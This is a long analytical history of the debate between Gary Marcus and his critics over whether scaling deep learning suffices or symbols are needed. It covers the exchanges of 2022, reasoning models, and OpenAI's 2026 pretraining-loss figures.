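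Marcus gives four general reasons for preferring hybrids. First, much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, and he thinks it foolish to make a system relearn it all from scratch. Second, deep learning still struggled with arithmetic. Third, symbols are better suited to exact reasoning and large databases, and engineers can formally verify a symbolic program. Fourth, nobody can see why a network gives the answer it does. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because recipes and history books are text, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a great deal of text. The argument from verification is the strongest, since it would still apply to a network that was nearly always right.

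### What Marcus predicted

In the essay, Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits," perhaps approaching diminishing returns, and that the field was "very likely" going to need symbols. His firmest claims were that deep learning would be only a tiny part of trustworthy AI and that no single approach would ever be enough. Altman had forecast that within a few years computers would think, read legal documents and give medical advice. Marcus replied, "Maybe, but maybe not." He gave no date or numerical forecast, and he did not write that progress would stop. He expressed some optimism about AI, for the first time in 40 years, because researchers were becoming more open to hybrids.

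Marcus argued that the field faced diminishing returns, which would slow progress, but the unqualified phrase "hitting a wall" in his title implied that progress would stop. People who took him to be announcing the end of progress were therefore interpreting the title correctly, even though they misunderstood his argument.

Marcus's own summaries of the essay also shifted. By 9 April he was tweeting that "Compositionality *is* the wall", in an exchange preserved on the wiki page *Gary Marcus*. Compositionality had long been central to his work, but in the essay he says little about it beyond remarking that symbols are better at representing how parts relate to wholes. In June he defined the wall as whatever was not improving with scale, which is hard to refute because some measure will nearly always be lagging. The following year, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, he listed among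 the essay's claims that hallucinations (confident false statements) were not going away and that large language models would not lead to AGI. In the essay he complains about fabricated nonsense and rejects "deep learning alone" as the way forward, so the list is a fair extension but considerably more definite. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he judged that the essay had been right and said he would only soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions is not progress in all.

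Critics also overstated Marcus's claim. Browning and LeCun wrote that he thought deep learning "incapable of further progress", which he denied. His essay supports a narrower claim, that more data and larger networks alone will not produce AI that people can trust with open-ended tasks. Steady improvement in language models does not refute this claim, and their continuing errors do not confirm it, because the next model might not make them.

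### Jokes, Gato and "The Game is Over"

OpenAI's leaders responded first, with mockery. In April, after the release of the image generator DALL-E 2, Altman took what Marcus calls a potshot at the essay. Marcus recalls in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI* that Altman called him a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had DALL-E 2 illustrate the essay's title and posted the result. The generator had garbled the words, which was a small piece of evidence for Marcus. LeCun joined in on Facebook on 7 May, but neither he nor OpenAI's leaders offered an argument.

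DeepMind presented Gato the same month. It was a "generalist" model that could perform 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Hype Around DeepMind's New AI Model Misses What's Actually Cool* (2022). The Next Web then ran an opinion piece claiming humans would never achieve AGI. On 14 May Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's creators, replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

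People usually quote only those two sentences, but The Independent's *'The Game is Over'* also gives de Freitas's list of what remained to be done. Models had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and "innovative data". Making models bigger is ordinary scaling and keeps the basic method, but a smarter memory could well need a new design. A month later, Marcus himself said that adding a memory in which a model could store and look up symbolic propositions would be a change of paradigm. De Freitas was therefore less committed to pure scaling than his slogan implies. He did dismiss "philosophy about symbols" in a second tweet, and The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new 'Gato' AI could lead to AGI* singled out that phrase as sure to draw a response from Marcus.

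In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the first post of his newsletter, Marcus called de Freitas brilliant but described his belief in scaling as hubris. He used "Alt Intelligence" to mean the pursuit of intelligence through ever larger systems, with little interest in what linguists or psychologists know about human intelligence.

LeCun also disagreed with de Freitas. On 17 May he posted a list of "obvious facts", reprinted in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, in which he wrote that scaling up was "necessary but not sufficient". He added that some fundamental concepts were still missing, and since nobody knew how many, nobody could say how long human-level AI would take. Ten days earlier he had made fun of the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. The two positions are compatible, because LeCun expected the missing concepts to come from within deep learning.

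### Hurdles or walls

LeCun and Browning set out that position in Noema in June, in the essay that accepts symbols but not the need to build them in. What it adds to the quarrel over the wall is a history. Critics had announced an insurmountable obstacle to neural networks in every period, as Browning and LeCun tell it, and researchers had got past each one:

| Period | The supposed wall | What got past it |
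|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Networks could not compute non-linear functions | Back-propagation, in the 1980s |
| 1980s | Networks were very hard to train | Simpler programs and standard architectures |
| 1990s | Too little data and computing power | Graphics cards and the ImageNet collection of images, in 2012 |
| 2010s | Too much need for hand-labelled data | Self-supervised learning, as in GPT-3 |

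Symbolic reasoning was the latest on the list. It demands precision, since moving the parentheses can change an answer, as when (3 − 2) − 1 gives 0 but 3 − (2 − 1) gives 2. Browning and LeCun admitted that networks could not yet do it reliably. DALL-E 2 could draw a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in spectacles and a tropical shirt, where every property belongs to one object. But when they asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes made the beagle pink or put the harness on the squirrel.

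Browning and LeCun argued that how one interprets such a failure depends on what one already believes about symbols. If symbolic reasoning comes in degrees, a model that gets the harness right half the time has partly learned it, and more training may teach it the rest. On the all-or-nothing view, which they attributed to Marcus, the model is only imitating symbolic reasoning, and improving the imitation is like trying to reach the Moon by climbing trees. They contrasted this with the view that a network can learn to reason with symbols as it learns anything else, by completing patterns in examples of people doing it.

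The history is good evidence against confident predictions of failure but poor evidence for scaling, because new methods removed most of the obstacles in the table and scale solved only the 1990s problem. This is consistent with the views of Browning and LeCun, who did not believe in scaling alone, and with those of Marcus, who was asking for new methods. Browning and LeCun added that researchers had tried hybrids since the 1980s and had often found them worse than plain networks. They did not want anyone to stop trying, however, and wrote that "people should go with what works".

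### Marcus's answer in Noema

Marcus replied in the same magazine in August, focusing on the statement that "everyone working in DL agrees" that symbol manipulation is necessary for human-like AI. He read this as a "monumental concession" because the field's leaders had called for replacing symbols over the previous decade. Manning, who had discussed innate priors with LeCun at Stanford in 2018, also sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position and doubted that the statement was true even in 2022. Marcus was right about the history, and Hinton, for one, had shown no sign of agreeing that symbol manipulation was necessary.

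Marcus conceded in principle the essay's main point, that networks can learn to manipulate symbols. "Of course it could", he wrote of symbol manipulation being learned, adding that he had allowed for this in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* but thought it unlikely. He then gave reasons for still thinking it unlikely.

Marcus's learnability argument was that small networks, mostly with three layers, had failed to acquire various symbolic operations, so there was no guarantee that any learning system would acquire them. That is true, but the lack of a guarantee is not a reason to expect failure. He updated the argument with Minerva, a Google language model trained for mathematics, which scored 50 per cent on a hard high-school test but still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. This was evidence of a real weakness in the models of the day, but results from 2022 could not show whether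 it was a hurdle or a wall, which was the question Browning and LeCun had asked. Later language models did far better on that kind of mathematics.

Babies can pick up abstract patterns at seven months, which suggests that people have some machinery for manipulating symbols early in life. Marcus complained, with reason, that Browning and LeCun ignored this evidence and wrote about maps and rituals instead. But seven months is long enough to learn something, and even an innate ability in humans would not show that a machine must have it from the start. Marcus also asked why, if a baby ibex can clamber down a mountainside shortly after birth, a new network should not have a little symbol manipulation "out of the box". That is a good argument for permitting built-in symbols, but it does not show that they are required, which is what Browning and LeCun had denied.

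Marcus had a stronger argument about LeCun's own plans. LeCun had recently published a design for an autonomous machine with six built-in modules, one of them hard-wired to compute the machine's "discomfort". Marcus asked why LeCun accepted that much innate structure but not innate symbols. Browning and LeCun objected on engineering grounds that training cannot work through discrete symbols. Marcus answered that symbols do not inherently rule out differentiation, and systems such as d'Avila Garcez's Logic Tensor Networks support his claim.

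Marcus's reply only partly answers the point. It shows that built-in symbols might be useful and that the networks of 2022 lacked reliable ones, but not that training could never supply them. He settled some of the remaining disagreement by definition. He counted networks that learn symbols as hybrids, and he wrote that whatever new ideas the field added would "by definition" belong to the innate foundation for acquiring symbols. Under these definitions, almost any success of deep learning would vindicate him. Browning and LeCun used "hybrid" for a system with a separate symbolic component that training cannot adjust, and the two sides still disagreed about that component.

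### Alexander and Marcus on larger models

While the Noema essays dealt mostly with built-in symbols, a quicker exchange in June between Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander concerned scale. Alexander had forecast that image generators would soon stop mixing up the details of a request, and had bet on it with a sceptical reader. In *My Bet* on 7 June, he defended his confidence by describing a cycle in which a company shows off a new model and a critic, "usually Gary Marcus", finds trivial tasks it fails and says that these require true intelligence. A larger model then does the tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

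Besides the GPT-3 failures from *Technology Review*, Alexander reran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and counted five to seven successes, depending on how strictly he marked them. For example, the newer model added one trophy to two trophies and got three, where GPT-2 had got five. In one of the doubtful cases, the model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", but Marcus wanted "English". *My Bet* defends the model's answer because hardly anyone from New Jersey tells another American that they speak fluent English, so someone who mentions being fluent probably means another language. When Alexander reworded the prompt to ask about a person's likely first language, the model answered English.

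Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly since GPT-2, but he denied that they had acquired anything like a cognitive model of the world. His most recent example used a prompting trick that had become popular a couple of weeks earlier. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made GPT-3 noticeably better at some benchmark problems. Marcus told Davis about the trick, and on his first attempt Davis found a question that GPT-3 still got wrong. He asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was that burying the cow takes a few hours and producing a new one takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

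The answer about the cow is as bad as any from 2020, but the trick turned out to matter more because it made a model write out intermediate steps, as reasoning models would later do at length.

Marcus also offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis, given full access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. His second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, discussed where they disagreed.

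Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion parameters, a figure he called "the irresponsible answer" because nobody knows how to make the comparison. By his rounded numbers, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how Marcus concluded from this that a network the size of the brain would fail. If GPT-2 could solve 20 per cent of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40, he asked, why should a later version not reach 100? Those percentages were hypothetical, and a curve can rise and then flatten. Alexander put the chance that pattern-matching could grow into reasoning in this way at close to 50–50. He said that the failures of small models could not rule it out, which is a correct objection to the claim that GPT-2 had been a test of the blank-slate view and had shown it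 to be inadequate.

Alexander also doubted that people have a separate faculty for modelling the world. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3, and he noted that a five-year-old isn't missing any part of the brain. He also cited interviews that the psychologist A. R. Luria had conducted in the Soviet Union. Luria told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The peasant said he had seen only black bears and did not talk of what he had not seen. Alexander took this to show that people aren't born with logical reasoning but build it from weaker abilities, probably something like predicting patterns, if their culture helps them.

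One child is a small sample, and the peasant's answer is awkward evidence because he went on to say that he would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear. That is sound reasoning about testimony, so he seems to have refused the exercise rather than failed at it. Marcus made a different objection in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, arguing that making human mistakes should not earn anyone credit for an AGI. People are bad at arithmetic, for example, but building a machine that was equally bad would be no achievement.

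Alexander closed with five forecasts, and Marcus answered each one:

| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | agreed |
| By 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | "deep learning based" too vague |
| The first AGI descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "descendant" too vague |
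| The same, and nobody has deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | 66% | accepted as a bet; 80% that symbols will be needed |
| The same, with no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | accepted as a bet; 90% that a shift will be needed |

Marcus subtracted Alexander's 66 per cent from 100 and concluded that Alexander saw a 34 per cent chance that AI would need symbols. That is slightly too high, because the fourth forecast includes the third, so 10 of the 34 points are for an AGI that does not descend from deep learning at all, with or without symbols. Alexander's probability for added symbols was between 24 and 34 per cent, far below Marcus's 80. They were much closer on whether a paradigm shift would be needed, with Alexander at 60 per cent and Marcus at 90. The Twitter exchange alone did not make clear that Alexander thought such a shift more likely than not.

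Marcus cited BIG-bench in support, a large collection of tests for language models that 442 authors had just published. Performance rose with scale on many of the tests but not on others, and the paper concluded that progress "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". This was better evidence than his own prompts because he had not chosen the tasks.

He also tried to say what would count as a new paradigm. A larger system that used a language model as one component and had a memory for symbolic propositions would count, but simply enlarging GPT-3 would not. He said he would post a video admitting that he was wrong if GPT-10 were "just like GPT-3", only bigger, and could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. This condition is stricter than it sounds because developers were already tuning their models with human feedback. If a system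 passed the film test after several years of such additions, he could still credit the additions rather than scale.

### Pinker and Aaronson

Pinker, who had worked on the past tense with Marcus 30 years earlier, joined the debate on 27 June with a guest essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He separated two questions that the others tended to conflate: whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 produces text, and whether engineers should enlarge such models or add "different mechanisms, like a knowledge database and propositional reasoning".

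On the human question, his argument did not depend on the model's blunders. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, which he put at 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Scaling up widens that gap. On the engineering question, he doubted that larger models would stop blundering, for Marcus and Davis's reasons, but he did not rule it out. This position is more defensible than treating every silly answer as evidence on both questions. He also observed that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show how well it could imitate them, but within a year large numbers of people were using its successors for both.

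Most of the exchange was about whether "general intelligence" means anything, rather than about symbols. Pinker thought it did not, because a mechanism is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, replied that a simulation of Einstein running a thousand times faster would surely qualify under any definition. Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, expected the engineering question to become much clearer by 2030, as people saw whether larger models learned to represent the world, reject absurd premises and produce original mathematical proofs. He was also struck that Marcus and Alexander differed much less in their probabilities than in their rhetoric.

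### AI Debate 3

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational relative of GPT-3, on 30 November. On 23 December Marcus and Boucher hosted their third Montreal.AI event, this time online, with 16 speakers and AGI as the theme. Marcus opened his talk by saying that deep learning still lacked abstraction, reasoning, compositionality and factuality.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the most sweeping criticism. He said that language models learn languages no human could acquire just as readily as they learn real ones, so they tell us nothing about human language, and that improving them only makes this worse. VentureBeat's *What we learned about AI and deep learning in 2022* presents the remark as an explanation of ChatGPT's factual errors, but Chomsky was addressing Pinker's first question. He argued that the models are useless as a theory of the mind, which could be true even of a model that gets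 its facts right.

Several speakers proposed hybrid systems. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, described one in which machine-learning models generate hypotheses, a module of explicit knowledge ranks them, and an automated reasoner works through the best ones. The system can then explain how it reached its answer, which he thought people would always need. Francesca Rossi of IBM based her design on Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. Fast solvers that rely on machine learning attempt a problem, slower and more symbolic solvers are available for unfamiliar problems, and a third module decides which to use. The fast solvers then train on the slow solvers' solutions. D'Avila Garcez again argued for neurosymbolic AI, now partly because it could work with less data and energy.

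Dileep George of DeepMind used the history of flight to warn against scaling. Aeroplanes first flew in 1903 and crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919, yet the airship *Hindenburg* was still carrying passengers until it burned in 1937. George's point was that enlarging the wrong design can look like the faster route for a time. That was true of airships, but the analogy doesn't show how to tell in advance which design is wrong.

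Marcus (2022) reports in *An epic AI Debate* that "sparks flew" when two speakers were noticeably more hopeful about existing methods. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks, said that researchers had in principle solved most of the problems under discussion decades ago, with networks that predict the consequences of actions and simulate them. When Rossi asked why current systems still lacked these abilities, Schmidhuber said the reason was mostly computational cost. His view gives scale a large role but does not depend on language models, whose limits he acknowledged.

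Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia gave a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, which he defined as a system able to do more than half of economically valuable human work. He thought the current paradigm would be enough with some key enhancements, though the ones he wanted were substantial. Systems would discover their own architectures and learning algorithms and generate their own training environments, with help from human data such as videos of people playing Minecraft. Much like Sutton, he reasoned that hand-designed solutions eventually give way to ones that machines find for themselves. Marcus said he would take Clune's bet.

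In the exchange reported in Tiernan Ray's ZDNET article *Machines that think like humans* (2022), Clune also asked the others why they should stop scaling now and add more structure, a question Alexander had been asking since June. Clune said that ChatGPT had fewer flaws than GPT-3, which had fewer than GPT-2, and that scaling up the same approach had fixed them each time. George doubted that the flaws were fewer and said that many algorithms improve with scale, so the important thing was how efficiently they did so. Marcus warned against settling too early on an answer that only seems to work.

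Yejin Choi of the University of Washington, who studies common sense, gave the most specific reply. She pointed out that ChatGPT was no larger than GPT-3, but that OpenAI had trained it on a huge amount of human feedback, at a rumoured cost of over $10 million. If she was right, the most impressive language model of 2022 improved on GPT-3 because people had rated its answers, not because OpenAI had made it bigger or built in symbols.

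## How positions on scaling moved, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after Marcus's essay argued that deep learning was hitting a wall. The model was plainly better than GPT-3.5, which the first version of ChatGPT used, and some readers of Marcus's newsletter took this as proof that he had been wrong about the wall. Marcus replied that the new models had memorised more but had no robust solution to any of the problems he had listed. Neither side could say how much of the improvement came from scale, because OpenAI kept the size of GPT-4 secret.

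### What OpenAI measured

Some of the missing evidence came out in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives figures for the company's pretraining since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Everything developers do to the model afterwards, such as tuning it on human feedback, is called post-training.

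*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The figures are log-perplexities, another name for the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an interview with the developers of GPT-4.5, explains that OpenAI uses such text because it knows its internal code is not on the web, so the models cannot have memorised it.

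overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The middle column below is e^(−L), the typical probability of the correct token when the log-perplexity is L:

| Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token | Significance, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | a model at this level began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
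| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | OpenAI expects further "transformative" abilities here |

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by only three percentage points, which seems small compared with the difference people noticed in use. Kaplan and colleagues had suspected in 2020 that a smooth loss curve might hide such changes. When the figures came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

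After GPT-4 the improvement nearly stopped. Cotra and Denain of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. The total fall over that period was roughly 0.07, less than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored little better. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

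This flat stretch may reflect problems with the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Still, the flat stretch fits what people in the industry were starting to say in late 2024.

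### The dispute over diminishing returns

In late 2024 the press reported that the leading companies were getting smaller gains from larger pretraining runs than they had hoped. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) collects some of the public remarks. The investor Marc Andreessen said in early November that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". A few weeks later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the scaling laws were "not physical laws" and compared them to Moore's law, as Marcus had in 2022. Nadella had little to gain by saying this, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer.

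Marcus felt vindicated. He told Hoffmann in an interview, *Not on the Best Path*, that companies doing big training runs were not getting the results they expected, and that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in his 2022 essay. He did use it before most people in the industry, but Kaplan and colleagues had said the same of their own curves two years earlier.

The phrase could describe two different disappointments. A larger model might predict text less well than the scaling law implies, in which case the law has broken down. Or the model's loss might match the law, but the model might still not be useful enough to justify its cost. Most of the argument in 2024 did not distinguish between these cases, and outsiders had no data to tell them apart.

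A company could spend ten times as much on computing and be disappointed by the result even if the scaling law held. One of GPT-4.5's developers explained that, by OpenAI's convention, each whole number in a GPT model's name stood for a hundredfold increase in scale, so a half-step meant about a tenfold increase. If scale here means computing power, then under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 the loss should fall by about 11 per cent, to 10^(−0.05) of its previous value.

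OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its log-perplexity was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from the following year, so the extra scale did make it better at predicting text. But it was slow and expensive to run, and OpenAI's smaller reasoning models were already better at mathematics. The same developer said that lower loss brings greater intelligence "in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". That may be true, but customers who wanted a proof or a working program could get better results for less money from other models. The evidence from GPT-4.5 therefore seems to count more against the hope people had attached to the scaling law than against the law itself.

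### Longer thinking

Those smaller models came from a different way of using computing power. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced a stronger one, o3, in December.

A transformer does about the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, however hard the question is. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of working before it answers therefore does roughly 2,000 times as much calculation as one that answers at once, and it can read back its intermediate results instead of having to hold everything inside the network.

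Longer reasoning also gives a model the chance to correct its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting all 50 right is about 36 per cent (0.98^50). If it learns to correct nine mistakes in ten, each step becomes 99.8 per cent reliable and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 90 per cent. This is why checking matters so much in mathematics and programming, where one bad step can spoil everything after it.

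Developers teach models to do this with reinforcement learning. They set problems whose answers a program can check, let the model write out its attempts, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This worked better than many researchers expected. Patel (2026) interviewed three of these researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and 张 summarises their explanations in Chinese in *我们距离RSI还有多远*.

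Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the company Zyphra, gave much of the credit to a stage before reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He said this stage takes the model about 80 per cent of the way to its final form, and reinforcement learning then refines a strategy the model largely has. He also argued that a model learning to imitate a worked solution has to match every token, including accidents of wording irrelevant to the answer. Reinforcement learning gives it a single bit, right or wrong, so the useful information is not lost among those details.

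Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, added that progress on a single task can be abrupt, with the success rate going from 0.5 to 90 per cent. These jumps look smooth when averaged over dozens of tasks. He also said that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, which protects the model's existing knowledge but limits how much can be added. On this account, a reasoning model depends heavily on its pretraining, even if pretraining alone would not have produced it.

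### Why both sides could claim the same models

With reasoning models, companies could increase two new quantities, the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning and the number of tokens the model writes before answering, which engineers call test-time compute. Results improve as either increases, at least for a while. Companies call both scaling, which is accurate because they are getting better results by using more computation. Nadella described test-time compute as the next thing to scale.

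Marcus could point to the same models as evidence that scaling had failed, because companies had changed the training signal and the way the models produce answers when scaling up the old method was bringing smaller gains. Whether this refutes the scaling hypothesis depends on how the basic method is defined. The method survived if it means training a transformer with a lot of computing power, but companies had to add something to it if it means next-token prediction on ever more text.

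The narrower reading is closer to what people argued about in 2020 and 2022. Marcus's opponents were defending larger versions of GPT-3, and it is hard to find anyone who specified in advance that reinforcement learning on checkable problems would be the missing part. So Marcus has a fair claim that larger models alone were not enough. But his remedy was symbols, and the new training did not add a symbolic reasoner. A reasoning model works through problems in text that the same network writes and reads. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" holds up better than either side's position, since its argument never depended on the methods in use at the time.

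Some researchers also questioned how far the models' longer written reasoning could be trusted. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became large enough. Critics replied that some of the required answers were longer than the models could write.

### Marcus's case in February 2025

On 19 February 2025, days before the release of GPT-4.5, *Fortune* published Marcus's fullest statement that pure scaling had failed. He estimated that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the premise that more data and more chips would produce AGI.

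Marcus's best evidence was Grok 3, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said it had used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. Yet it described to Marcus, without any hedging, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known machine-learning researcher, found that it still sometimes made mistakes in simple mathematics and spelling. The mathematician Daniel Litt had found serious hallucinations in Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports. Marcus also cited an announcement in which OpenAI implied that it did not yet have GPT-5 and would not get there just by building bigger clusters and gathering more data. Stanford's natural language processing group called this "the final admission" that simply scaling was no longer working.

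Some of his other examples are much weaker. He mentions that the payments company Klarna had become less enthusiastic about AI and that the makers of a wearable AI pin had sold their business for parts, but companies abandon products for many reasons. He also quotes de Freitas's May 2022 tweet with "[etc]" in place of the requests for smarter memory and innovative data.

Marcus expected test-time compute to help for some time on some kinds of problems, but he doubted that it would rescue the industry, for three reasons. Companies were all demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where they could generate huge amounts of verified data, and he thought it unlikely to work as well in the open-ended world. The newest systems still hallucinated. They were also expensive to run, so customers who paid more and still found errors would be disappointed.

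One reply is that Grok 3 is poor evidence that the scaling law has failed. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, fifteen times the computing power should reduce the loss by about 13 per cent, and a model that has improved by that much can easily still make up events such as earthquakes. Marcus could accept this, because he argued in 2022 that the loss does not measure comprehension. But if he does, the persistence of errors does not show that scaling has stopped working as it did before.

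A second reply was that pretraining was still improving, but unnoticed. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) recalls saying throughout 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", and that reinforcement learning and the software around the models had taken all the attention. OpenAI's later figures support him for 2026. For 2025 they offer little support beyond GPT-4.5, and Marcus's description of that year was more accurate than his critics acknowledged.

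The most damaging reply to Marcus concerns test-time compute. He was right that mathematics and programming would benefit first because answers there are easy to check, but he badly underestimated how far the gains would go and how much those two fields matter. Software is a large part of the economy, and companies also use it to build the next model. His conclusion in *Fortune* was more moderate than the headline. He wrote that scaling "may be part of the solution" but that reliable AI would probably need new ideas. Few people at the companies would have disputed that, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which they had just developed, was arguably one such idea.

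### GPT-5 and the months after it

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people were disappointed. It was a good model, but they had waited more than two years for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and GPT-5 looked like a modest improvement on the reasoning models OpenAI already sold. Sceptics took the disappointment as evidence against scaling.

The figures from 2026 suggest that GPT-5's launch was a weak test of scaling. Under OpenAI's old naming convention, GPT-5 should have been a hundred times the scale of GPT-4. But GPT-5.2, released some months later, was still close to GPT-4 in log-perplexity, so it is very unlikely that GPT-5 was pretrained in the same way at a hundred times the scale. Its improvements came from other sources. The launch was evidence that OpenAI had not yet found it worthwhile to build a model of that scale, but it left open what such a model would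 have been like.

The gloom lasted about three months. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, dates a turning point in AI programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Programmers used it with Claude Code, a harness, which is ordinary code that runs a model's tools and feeds the results back to it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described the models as getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". At about that time, Adam Tornhill stopped writing code by hand after almost four decades and began directing agents instead. As with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a modest measured improvement made a large practical difference, though this time the harness contributed a good deal to it.

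### What the main figures said before and after

In 2022 Sam Altman mocked Marcus as a mediocre sceptic. In November 2023 he told the Cambridge Union that there was still a lot to gain from language models and that the peak of the hill they were climbing was "still pretty far away", but that a system that could discover new physics would need another breakthrough. Marcus presented this as a conversion, but it was only a partial one. Altman had stopped suggesting that scale would do everything, but discovering new physics is well beyond an ordinary person's ability, and he did not say that progress was slowing or suggest that the breakthrough would involve symbols.

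By November 2026 Altman had the opposite worry. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that he and Greg Brockman now want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase. Altman called Pachocki's figures the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, because a shared measure of pretraining could help the companies set common limits. Limiting pretraining only makes sense if one believes that more of it would produce something dangerous, and in that respect Altman is closer to the believers in scale of 2020 than he was in 2023.

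LeCun's position on scaling has changed little. Marcus correctly lists him among the people who ridiculed the 2022 essay. LeCun wrote that cars with AI-powered driving assistance "aren't hitting walls, or anything else either", but he already doubted that scale would be enough. He has since left Meta for his own company and become more critical of language models. He still expects machines to learn the concepts that present models lack, so he is no closer to Marcus on built-in symbols.

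Bengio had doubted scaling in 2019, but he later turned to safety research because of a different objection to current methods. He wants systems that people can trust, and his "scientist AI" would be needed even if scaling worked perfectly. In August 2025 he joined three other researchers in Montreal for a panel called *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (IJCAI, 2025), and the organisers listed timelines and safety among its subjects.

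O'Neill is an example from a younger generation. In the conversation with Patel, he asked how far transformers with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. He thought progress might eventually require a fundamentally new technique, and that existing AI might be unable to invent it, in which case the field would stall. This serious doubt about the current approach has nothing to do with variables or rules. He compared the invention needed to the decision to train the first GPT models on predicting text, when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games.

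People who lose faith in language models can therefore turn to several alternatives, only some of which are hybrids. Marcus tended to count every such doubter as support for his case. Their doubts support his position on scale, but he needs separate evidence for his position on symbols. He was fairly modest about hybrids when he spoke to Hoffmann, saying that joining neural networks to classical AI would not be sufficient but "might get us part of the way there".

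### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, surveyed researchers on both questions. It published the results in March 2025 in a report with chapters by a panel of 24 experienced researchers led by Francesca Rossi (AAAI, 2025). Dietterich was on the panel, and Bengio contributed to the chapter on AGI. Of the 475 respondents, about 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America.

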